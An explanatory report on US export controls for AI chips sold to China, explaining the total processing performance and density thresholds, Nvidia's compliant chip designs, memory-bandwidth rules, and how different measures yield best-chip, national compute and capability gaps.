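# How effective are AI chip export controls? Modelling the performance gap they leave between countries

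## What the controls restrict and what a performance gap measures

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and some other countries. Companies need permission to ship these chips there from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. Analysts often judge the policy by estimating how much more computing power an unrestricted country can obtain than a restricted one. Published estimates range from about three times as much to more than twenty times, and much of the variation arises because analysts measure different things.

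### What an AI chip does

The models behind chatbots and similar products are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To process a sentence, a computer turns the words into a grid of numbers, multiplies it by grids of parameters, and repeats the step through many layers. Nearly all of this work is multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. An AI chip is a processor that does many of these multiplications at once. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), each of the matrix units that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2017 multiplied two four-by-four grids in one tick of the chip's clock, using 64 multiply-and-add steps. One chip holds hundreds of these units, and later generations take larger grids.

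Training sets a model's parameters. Software runs the model on an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the parameters after each batch. Training the largest models of 2023 took roughly 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single H100 would need 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years. Ten thousand H100s would need twelve days if the work were split perfectly, though real runs take a few times longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. To get this much computing power, developers connect chips in clusters, which have grown quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, while xAI's Colossus had 200,000 in 2024. Running a finished model can also take many chips, because a popular service runs many copies of it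 at once.

The bit width is the number of binary digits, or bits, that a chip uses to store each number. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and eight bits only 256, so a narrower format rounds more coarsely. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, reports that each halving of the bit width roughly doubles the operations a chip performs per second. A figure for a chip's speed therefore means little unless the bit width is also given. Developers have learned to work with the coarser rounding, and the usual formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

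A model's parameters are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking layers of memory and placing the stack next to the processor. The size of this memory determines how many chips a model occupies. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and the standard H100 has 80, so holding the model takes thirteen chips. At 16 bits it takes twenty-five. The speed of the memory matters just as much, because a chatbot writes its answer a fragment of a word at a time, and the chip has to read parameters from memory again for every fragment. A chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory is therefore idle for much of the time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double.

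Very few companies can make any of this. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia accounted for about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and for over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use. AMD, also American, sells competing chips, and Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. These firms send their designs to one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the HBM. China's leading designer is Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips. US controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it now relies on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which must use older machines. SMIC nonetheless reached 7-nanometre production in 2022, a generation or so behind the process Nvidia uses. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the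 Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how SMIC did this by exposing each complex pattern in several passes.

### The licence and its purpose

That narrow supply chain gives a government a way to restrict access to chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to withhold, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can decline to ship.

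The controls work through export licences, government documents that each permit one particular export transaction. About 95 per cent of the items that leave the United States need no licence, according to the Commerce Department's guide *U.S. Export Licenses*. BIS keeps a control list for goods with both civilian and military uses, and the exporter must work out whether its product is on the list and who will use it.

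The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added advanced AI chips, and the computers that contain them, to that list in October 2022. Its stated purpose, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), was to limit China's "ability to obtain advanced computing chips" and its ability to develop AI and supercomputers for uses contrary to US national security and foreign policy. The uses it named were faster battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and the surveillance of citizens. Most licence applications would face a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse them by default. BIS also restricted the machines for making chips, so that China would find it harder both to buy high-end chips and to manufacture them, according to its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor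 Manufacturing Items* (2022).

That statement of purpose sets no target, either as a ratio of computing power or as a number of months by which China should trail, so outside analysts have supplied their own. Harithas reads the controls as one half of a race towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, and complains that without agreed measures of success analysts count what is easy to count. How much a gap matters depends on the aim. A tenfold national disadvantage will not stop a determined government from finding the few thousand good chips that a laboratory may need to simulate warheads. It could well be decisive for a company that needs hundreds of thousands of them to train the world's best model.

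The list of restricted countries has changed more than once. From 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), licence requirements apply to countries under a US arms embargo (including China and Hong Kong), Macau, and other groups of countries that the United States treats as a national security or missile technology concern. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned users there, because of the risk of diversion, in which a lawfully sold chip moves on to a buyer or country without a licence. The same rule covers data centres abroad that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China. BIS explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)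 that customers should not use "remote computing arrangements" to get around the restrictions.

A licence requirement is also weaker than a ban. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that in January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licences to eligible Chinese buyers of chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, and began to review their applications case by case. "Restricted" therefore covers a range of conditions, so an estimate of the gap has to specify which rules it assumes, and on which date.

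### One unit for many kinds of chip

Comparing whole countries requires adding up chips of very different performance, usually in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For older chips that cannot calculate in 8 bits, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that 16-bit rates are compared instead. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world's stock of about 20 million AI chips came to somewhat more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip was weaker than an H100.

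Besides a chip's dense speed, manufacturers advertise a doubled speed that the chip reaches only when half of the numbers in a grid are zeros it can skip. CSIS used the doubled figure when it credited each H100 with 4 petaflops, or 4 × 10^15 operations a second. Comparing a doubled figure with a dense figure for another country's chips introduces a twofold error.

Even when everyone counts H100-equivalents in the same way, the unit reflects only a chip's specifications on paper. It leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two countries with equal totals may be able to run quite different amounts of AI. This omission is becoming more serious. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year by an index that includes memory and chip-to-chip communication, while plain 8-bit capacity grew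 2.6-fold.

### Three gaps

In public debate, "the gap" can mean at least three quantities. The best-chip gap is the speed of the best chip on sale in an unrestricted country divided by the speed of the best chip that exporters may ship to a restricted country. Speed here means total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the US rules, which takes bit width into account. The national compute gap is one country's total AI computing capacity divided by another's, for a stated year and counting method. The capability lag is the number of months by which one country's best AI models trail another's on the same tests.

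An invented example shows how much they can differ. Country A can buy any chip, while Country B may import only chips with a speed of 2, in arbitrary units. B starts with more chips than A. In the second year, A buys 50 chips of a new model and B buys 500 more of the old model it is allowed.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best chip on sale in A | 4 | 8 |
| Best chip B may import | 2 | 2 |
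| Best-chip gap (A ÷ B) | 2 | 4 |
| A's total | 100 chips, 400 units | 150 chips, 800 units |
| B's total | 300 chips, 600 units | 800 chips, 1,600 units |
| National compute gap (A ÷ B) | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Over the year, the best-chip gap has doubled in A's favour, while B's total computing power has gone from one and a half times A's to twice A's. B needs more electricity, floor space and wiring to achieve this, which the totals don't count. The figures in the table don't determine the capability lag. B's developers might shorten it from twelve months to eight by training on answers from A's models, or let it lengthen by using their chips to serve customers instead of training new models.

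All three gaps between the United States and China have so far favoured the United States, but their sizes are largely unrelated. For single chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate a gap of 23.6 under the rules of early 2025 and 3.54 after Washington agreed to allow H200 exports. For national totals, CSIS projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States at the end of 2025 and 4.6 million in China, a ratio of about three. CSIS counted all chips equally, regardless of their computing power, and left out smuggled chips, which made up roughly a third of China's computing power by Epoch AI's median estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and weights chips by computing power. It finds that 72 per cent of the capacity added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about seven.

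Harithas doubts that national totals are the right measure, arguing that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up, and that it could already match the largest American clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips. Later evidence weakens that claim. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. A single site doesn't show what China could do if it pooled all its chips, but it suggests that concentrating them is harder than the national totals imply.

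The models themselves look much closer. On an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) puts the lag at up to nine months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent between the two countries' top models, from Stanford University's AI Index. This figure measures the gap in scores rather than time. Both kinds of figure can be right, because several months of progress may add only a few points when scores on a test bunch together near the top.

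### The world without the controls

None of these figures alone measures the effect of the controls, because measuring it requires a comparison with what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe. American companies might have owned far more chips than Chinese ones even without the controls, simply because they spend more.

B is ahead in the invented example, but the restriction on B may still have worked. Suppose an unrestricted B would have bought 300 of the fast new chips in the second year. It would then own 3,000 units instead of 1,600, so the restriction reduced its computing power by nearly half. If the new chips were scarce and B could have bought only 150, it would own 1,800 units, and the reduction would be about a tenth. The observed numbers are the same in both cases, so any judgment of the restriction depends on an assumption about sales that never took place.

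The real case requires several guesses of this kind. AI companies want more chips than manufacturers can supply, so without controls, some of the extra chips sold to China would have otherwise gone to other buyers. Huawei would have kept its access to TSMC and might have built better chips, or it might have lost its Chinese customers to Nvidia. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that controls also give the restricted country a strong reason to develop substitutes, an effect that an estimate over one or two years will barely capture.

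Their calculation compares the fastest Nvidia chip that a buyer could obtain each year in three cases: with no controls, under the 2022 rules, and under the 2025 rules. They explicitly assume that the controls work and that no company beyond the controls' reach sells a comparable chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) shows how much the first assumption requires. Officials would need to verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted users from renting equivalent computing or combining many weaker chips. The controls by themselves provide none of these abilities.

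The capability lag is hard to interpret for a similar reason. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the sources of Chinese capability into domestic ones (computing, talent and data) and ones that come from the United States, including smuggled chips and distillation, the training of a model on another model's answers. They want to know what the gap would become if American companies slowed down, which can't be inferred from the present lag because it combines both kinds of source. For the same reason, the lag doesn't show how well the chip controls work. A lag of seven months could result from controls that severely restrict computing while distillation makes up much of the loss, or from controls so easily evaded that Chinese developers were never very short of chips.

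## How the rules decide which chips may be exported

Whether a chip needs an export licence depends mainly on its published specifications. The exporter multiplies a few of these numbers and compares the result with thresholds in 3A090, the US control list's entry for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created this entry in October 2022 and rewrote it a year later, after Nvidia designed chips that fell just outside it.

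### Calculating total processing performance

In its October 2023 text, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines total processing performance (TPP) as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit width

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step consists of two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers also count both when they advertise trillions of operations per second, so the exporter only has to multiply the data-sheet figure by the bit width.

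Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip of 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The 8-bit figure gives the same result because the speed doubles as the width halves. If a chip's results differ, the highest counts. Exporters must also use the speed for dense calculations, not the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for sparse ones.

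The 2022 text was less clear about bit width. It used the width of the longest input or output of an operation, but AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. On a literal reading, the A100 would have scored 312 × 32, or 9,984. Companies complained that they couldn't tell what to count as an operation, and in 2023 BIS decided to count only the width of the numbers being multiplied.

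### The 2022 test and the chips that avoided it

Under the October 2022 rule, exporting a chip to China required a licence if its TPP was 4,800 or more and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. That rate counted both directions and all connections except those to the chip's working memory. The data-rate condition was aimed at clusters, whose chips constantly pass results to one another. The A100 (TPP 4,992, 600 gigabytes per second) and the H100 (TPP 15,832, 900 gigabytes per second) met both conditions.

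Nvidia only had to get below one of the two limits, and it chose the one on link speed. The A800 was an A100 with the link cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with the same cut. The limit also covers the ordinary connection to the host computer, which brings the totals to 464 and 528, still under the limit of 600. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the chips inside as basically identical to the restricted ones, although the H800 also lost most of its speed on 64-bit numbers. That loss made no difference to the chip test, but Nvidia may have had in mind a separate restriction on supercomputers. BIS defines supercomputers partly by 64-bit speed, and about 1,500 ordinary H100s would have triggered the restriction.

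A slower link between chips was a modest handicap. BIS concluded in 2023 that chips below its original limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that it compensated for the slow link by dividing the work among the chips differently.

### What performance density adds

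The October 2023 revision removed the link condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. This brought the A800 and the H800 under the control. (In the same document, BIS told one commenter that it had kept the condition, but the text of the control no longer contains it.)

With only a TPP limit, a company could have split a powerful chip into several weaker ones. BIS wanted to prevent buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would be just as powerful in combination. It therefore added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100 measures 826 mm², so its density is 6.04. If Nvidia had split the design into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664, far below the 4,800 limit. Each chip's density would still have been 6.04, because its area would have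 shrunk along with its performance.

Category 3A090.a, the stricter of two categories, covers chips with

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

The three pieces would need licences under the second line. If the chip were split into four, the pieces would not, because each would have a TPP of 1,248. But a buyer would need about thirteen of them to match one H100, plus the boards and cables to connect them. The limits of 4,800 and 5.92 are both just below the A100's values, which suggests that BIS used that chip as its benchmark.

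Only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area. Otherwise, a designer could lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

Category 3A090.b covers a band of weaker data-centre chips:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Exporters could send these to China without an ordinary licence if they notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days. How much performance a designer may offer therefore depends on the size of the chip:

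| Chip area | No notice or licence | Notice to BIS | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 mm² | TPP below 1,600 | – | 1,600 and above |
| 500 mm² | TPP below 1,600 | 1,600 to 2,960 | 2,960 and above |
| 814 mm² (H100) | TPP below 2,400 | 2,400 to 4,800 | 4,800 and above |

The entry exempts chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as many gaming graphics cards. BIS added this exemption to keep the control from covering more and more consumer products as they became faster.

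### The H20

Nvidia responded with three more chips for China, and each stopped just short of a different limit. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.14, against a limit of 3.2, and the L2 has a TPP of 1,544, against 1,600. Applying both versions of the rule to Nvidia's specifications for its main server modules gives these results:

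| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Link (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

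The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but has about 85 per cent less arithmetic speed. Nvidia had little choice, because a smaller chip with the same TPP would have exceeded the density rule's limit of 3.2. Matching the arithmetic speed of one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, and therefore 6.7 times as much advanced silicon, so the rule raises the manufacturing cost of compliant computing power as well as limiting each chip's speed.

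All these limits date from October 2023, though some analyses date them later. Del Sozzo and colleagues list them under the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025 and use them in their estimate for "the 2025 regulations". The Bureau of Industry and Security presented that framework as an expansion of existing controls, and its main change was to extend the licence requirement for 3A090.a chips to the whole world. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, 2026), but the thresholds didn't depend on the framework. The estimated gap for 2025 therefore shows the effect of the 2023 thresholds after Nvidia's unrestricted chips had improved for two more years.

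### When the data sheet can't be trusted

The test relies on the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. That works for Nvidia, which has good reason to advertise its chips' full speed, but less well for a company that orders chips from a contract manufacturer and understates what they can do.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why a manufacturer may not notice that a chip it makes exceeds the export limits. Its contract may forbid it to examine the design, and performance is hard to work out from a design file anyway. A customer can also take chips that appear to be within the limits and have another company package them into a faster product. BIS had told manufacturers to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors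 and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits.

The rules now reverse the burden of proof for certain advanced chips. Manufacturers must treat these chips as 3A090.a products, which need a licence for any destination, unless an approved designer or packaging company is involved or the designer meets other criteria. Transistor counts and manufacturing processes are poorer guides to AI performance than TPP, but a manufacturer can check them.

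### What TPP leaves out

Like the H100-equivalent, TPP measures only arithmetic. The 3A090 test has ignored the links between chips since the 2023 revision, and it has never included the size or speed of their memory. The H20 has a TPP below 4,800, but its memory is larger and faster than the standard H100's (96 gigabytes at 4,000 gigabytes per second, against 80 gigabytes at 3,350 gigabytes per second). It also keeps the H100's full 900-gigabyte-per-second link, which the 2022 rule would also have allowed at that TPP.

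By a rough calculation, the H20 can generate text for a single user faster than the H100. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes, which the chip must read once for each fragment of text. The H100 can read the model about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times. At that rate, the H20 needs only about 8 trillion of the 296 trillion operations per second it can perform at 8 bits, so its lower arithmetic speed doesn't slow it down.

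Companies normally serve many users together, reading the parameters once and using them for everyone's answer. Each additional user adds arithmetic but no further reading of the parameters. On these figures, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295, and with enough users the H100 produces 6.7 times as much text as the H20. This overstates the H100's advantage, because a chip also has to store and read the text of each user's conversation, and the model leaves only 10 gigabytes free on an H100, compared with 26 on an H20. Training a large model is more like serving many users, because it takes a great deal of arithmetic for each reading of the parameters. Comparing chips by TPP is therefore a fair guide to training but can be badly wrong about running a finished model. When the government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia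 disclosed that the requirement also covered other chips with the same memory or link bandwidth.

The measure also leaves out software. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, AMD's best chip of 2025 was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's at 16 bits, but they judge AMD's programming tools to be less efficient and less widely supported, so developers may get less out of the chip. A Chinese chip with new, unfamiliar software could have the same problem, and its TPP wouldn't reflect that.

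### Controls on memory

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted memory as a separate product. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added category 3A090.c, which covers stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), companies based in the United States and certain allied countries may still make some shipments without a licence if the stacks deliver less than 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

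The category doesn't apply to memory that is already in the same package as a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20, the best American chip on sale in China, with its fast memory. Chinese companies could not buy the same kind of memory for their own processors without a licence, so the measure weakens Chinese chips.

The rules for complete chips have included memory bandwidth since January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the H200 with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, and the MI325X with 20,800 and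 6,000. The AMD chip is within 1 per cent of the TPP limit, so BIS seems this time to have set the limits to fit existing chips.

The 2023 limits still apply alongside those of 2026, so an H200 falls under 3A090.a and needs a licence. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country, so the exporter's data sheet is no longer enough.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

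The limit of 4,800 has stayed the same since 2022, while the best chips have become many times faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that chip performance for 16-bit arithmetic doubles every 1.43 years. If that rate continues, the best chip's performance will grow by a factor of 2^(t/1.43) in t years. A limit equal to the performance of today's best chip would then be about one eleventh of the best chip's performance in five years.

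If the limit instead moves with the best chips, the gap stays constant. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, report that the Trump administration plans to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". At the same rate of progress, an 18-month delay means a gap of a factor of 2^(1.5/1.43), or about two, and a three-year delay means a factor of about four. In practice the gap would change in jumps, because companies release new chips every year or two. Officials would also have to decide whether the 18 months begin when a chip goes on sale or when a better one replaces it.

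Moving limits have precedents. Phillips-Robins, who advised the US commerce secretary from 2023 to 2025, and Tan write that before 2022 American officials generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. BIS has also raised its limits for ordinary computers as they improved, and in 2023 it was raising one of them from 29 to 70 on a scale of weighted operations per second. The 2022 controls broke with this approach. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. A fixed limit suits that goal because the lead grows without any further decision.

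The case for moving the limit is commercial. Once Chinese companies can make chips well above a fixed limit, the control still keeps American sellers out of the market but denies Chinese buyers less and less. However, a limit tied to the best American chip would let China buy better chips as American ones improved, even if its own improved slowly. Phillips-Robins and Tan would therefore tie the limit to the best chip that China makes in commercial quantities. They estimate that the H200 has 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, which implies a limit of about 12,000 today, well below the 21,000 in the January 2026 rule. American sellers could then compete with Huawei on equal terms without offering anything much better. This seems the most defensible of the moving limits if the aim is to preserve a lead in hardware, though it depends on knowing what Huawei can produce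 in volume.

These rules limit the quality of exported chips but not their number, and enough H200s could support a competitive model. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on competition with China, has proposed allowing exports only while the computing power of American AI data centres is at least ten times China's. Phillips-Robins and Tan prefer a target of eight or nine to one, slightly below their estimate of the current ratio, so that some sales could continue.

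A ratio is much harder to administer than a limit on TPP, which an exporter can check in a few minutes. Officials would need to know how many chips China makes, imports and smuggles, and how long the chips last. For Huawei's production in 2025 alone, the administration estimated 200,000 AI chips and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Moolenaar suggests that the intelligence agencies calculate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that a wrong figure would apply to a whole year of orders, and the chips sold under it would stay in use for years after it was corrected.

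## The gap between the best chips on each side

Del Sozzo and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the best chips on each side by total processing performance (TPP). They found a gap of 23.6 under the 2025 rules and 3.54 after the H200 decision. Their arithmetic is sound, but other reasonable choices of bit width, memory, price and date give gaps from less than two to almost sixty.

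### How the study compares chips

The dataset covers 102 data-centre chips that Nvidia released up to 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues recorded the peak speed Nvidia advertises for each chip, using online databases where Nvidia had published too little. For its newest chips, Nvidia mostly gives figures for a server with eight of them, so the researchers calculated the speed of a single chip from those figures.

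They then applied the export thresholds to each chip's speed, silicon area and link bandwidth. For each year, they recorded the highest TPP a buyer could obtain with no controls, under the October 2022 rule, and under the 2025 rules, which kept the October 2023 thresholds. A chip stays in the comparison after its release, so the best available TPP never falls. They mostly left out the limits on memory sold separately because they found no public data on the area of memory stacks.

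The best chip available in 2025 was Nvidia's B300 without export controls and the H20 under that year's rules. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that these rules limited exports to a performance level Nvidia had surpassed in 2020. Permission to sell the H200 raised that limit to a level Nvidia surpassed in 2024.

The gap under the 2022 rule is also 3.54. Del Sozzo and colleagues note the match but don't explain it. The gaps match because the H800, the best chip that the 2022 rule allowed, has the same arithmetic speed as the H200 and the H100.

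That figure probably overstates what the 2022 rule would have achieved by 2025. If the rule had stayed in force, Nvidia could have sold a B300 with slower links, as it did with the H100, and the gap would have been close to one. The study counts only chips that exist, and this one doesn't because the government stopped allowing such sales in 2023.

The gap of 23.6 also depends partly on what Nvidia chose to build. Nvidia could have exported a chip the size of the H100 with a TPP of almost 4,800 by notifying the government instead of getting a licence, which would have cut the gap to about 12.

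### Recalculating the two figures

The table gives the specifications used in the rest of the comparison. All speeds are for dense arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second. Rubin is the generation that followed the B300 in 2026.

| | H20 | H200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 148 | 990 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit speed | 296 | 1,979 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit speed | – | – | 14,000 | 35,000 |
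| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 8,000 | 22,000 |
| Memory size (GB) | 96 | 141 | 270 | 288 |

At each chip's highest-scoring bit width, the TPP is:

- B300: 14,000 × 4 = 56,000
- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Dividing 56,000 by 2,368 gives 23.6, and dividing it by 15,832 gives 3.54, so both results match the published figures. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that is the doubled speed for sparse calculations. Using that number by mistake would give a gap of only 1.8 instead of 3.54.

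The first decimal place of 23.6 means very little, because the speed of the B300 is slightly uncertain. Nvidia's current specifications give 108,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second for a server with eight B300s, or 13,500 trillion for each chip, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* gives the same figure. At that speed, the gaps are 22.8 and 3.41. The version in Nvidia's 72-chip racks reaches 15,000 trillion, which makes the gaps 25.3 and 3.79.

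### How much comes from 4-bit arithmetic

A chip's TPP is usually the same at every bit width, but the B300's is higher at 4 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that its 4-bit arithmetic is about 3.1 times as fast as its 8-bit arithmetic. Its TPP is 36,000 at both 8 bits (4,500 × 8) and 16 bits, which is 15.2 times the H20's and 2.3 times the H200's. Over a third of the headline gap therefore comes from the B300's extra speed at 4 bits.

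Nvidia's B200, the predecessor of the B300, has a TPP of 36,000 at 4, 8 and 16 bits. The B300 is one and a half times as fast at 4 bits but, according to SemiAnalysis, no faster at 8 or 16. The best-chip gap rose from 15.2 to 23.6 when the B300 came out, even though a company that trains its models at 8 bits would gain no arithmetic speed from it.

A chip's 4-bit speed is more relevant to running a finished model than to training one. Training changes each parameter by tiny amounts, and a 4-bit format, which can hold only sixteen different values, rounds many of those changes away. A finished model no longer changes, so developers can often store each parameter in 4 bits with little loss of quality. Nvidia (2025) labelled the 4-bit speed on its B300 server data sheet "inference", meaning running a finished model, and the 8-bit speed "training". The fairer figure for training in 2025 is therefore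 15.2.

Even the ratio of 23.6 understates the B300's advantage over the H20 when running a model at 4 bits. The H20 and the H200 have no circuits for the kind of 4-bit arithmetic the B300 performs. As SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* explains, operators of an H200 can still save memory by storing a model's parameters in 4 bits. But the chip has to convert them to a wider format before multiplying, so the arithmetic is no faster. The B300 therefore performs 14,000 trillion operations per second while the H20 performs 296 trillion, a ratio of 47. Against the H200, the ratio is 7.1. TPP halves these ratios because it counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one. That discount is reasonable if the narrower format makes the answers worse, but if the answers are just as good, a 4-bit operation is worth as much to the user as an 8-bit one.

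So 23.6 describes neither kind of work well, though it is the correct gap in the legal measure, which Del Sozzo and colleagues had to use to apply the thresholds. Elsewhere in the paper they object to mixing bit widths, as "Huang's law" does. This is the claim, named after Nvidia's Jensen Huang, that the company's chips became a thousand times faster in eight years, which implies growth of 138 per cent a year. It compares 16-bit speed in 2016 with sparse 4-bit speed in 2024. At a constant 16 bits, Del Sozzo and colleagues find growth of 62 per cent a year. They also doubt that bit widths can keep shrinking, and if they are right, the gap will soon stop growing for this reason.

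A 16-bit comparison that includes AMD, whose MI355X was slightly faster than the B300, gives a gap of about 17 with the H20.

### Memory bandwidth

The gap in memory bandwidth is far smaller. The B300 reads about 8,000 gigabytes per second from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), twice as much as the H20 and 1.7 times as much as the H200. An Nvidia data sheet implies a slightly lower figure for the B300, listing 62,000 gigabytes per second for eight chips, or 7,750 each.

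As in the comparison of the H20 with the H100, the gap for a chatbot operator falls between the memory gap and the arithmetic gap, depending on the number of users. With 20 simultaneous users of the same 70-billion-parameter model, the H20 and the B300 both spend most of their time waiting for memory, and the B300 produces twice as much text. With 100 users, the H20 has reached its arithmetic limit while the B300 still has plenty of capacity to spare, and the B300 produces 5.4 times as much text. With 300 users, both chips are at their arithmetic limits, and the B300 produces the full 15.2 times as much. These figures leave out long conversations, which narrow the gap.

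The H200 decision therefore changes memory bandwidth much less than TPP. A Chinese buyer who replaces the H20 with the H200 gets 6.7 times the arithmetic speed but only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. Companies that train models or serve many users gained a great deal, while those that use their chips to give a few users fast answers gained little, because the H20 was already good at that.

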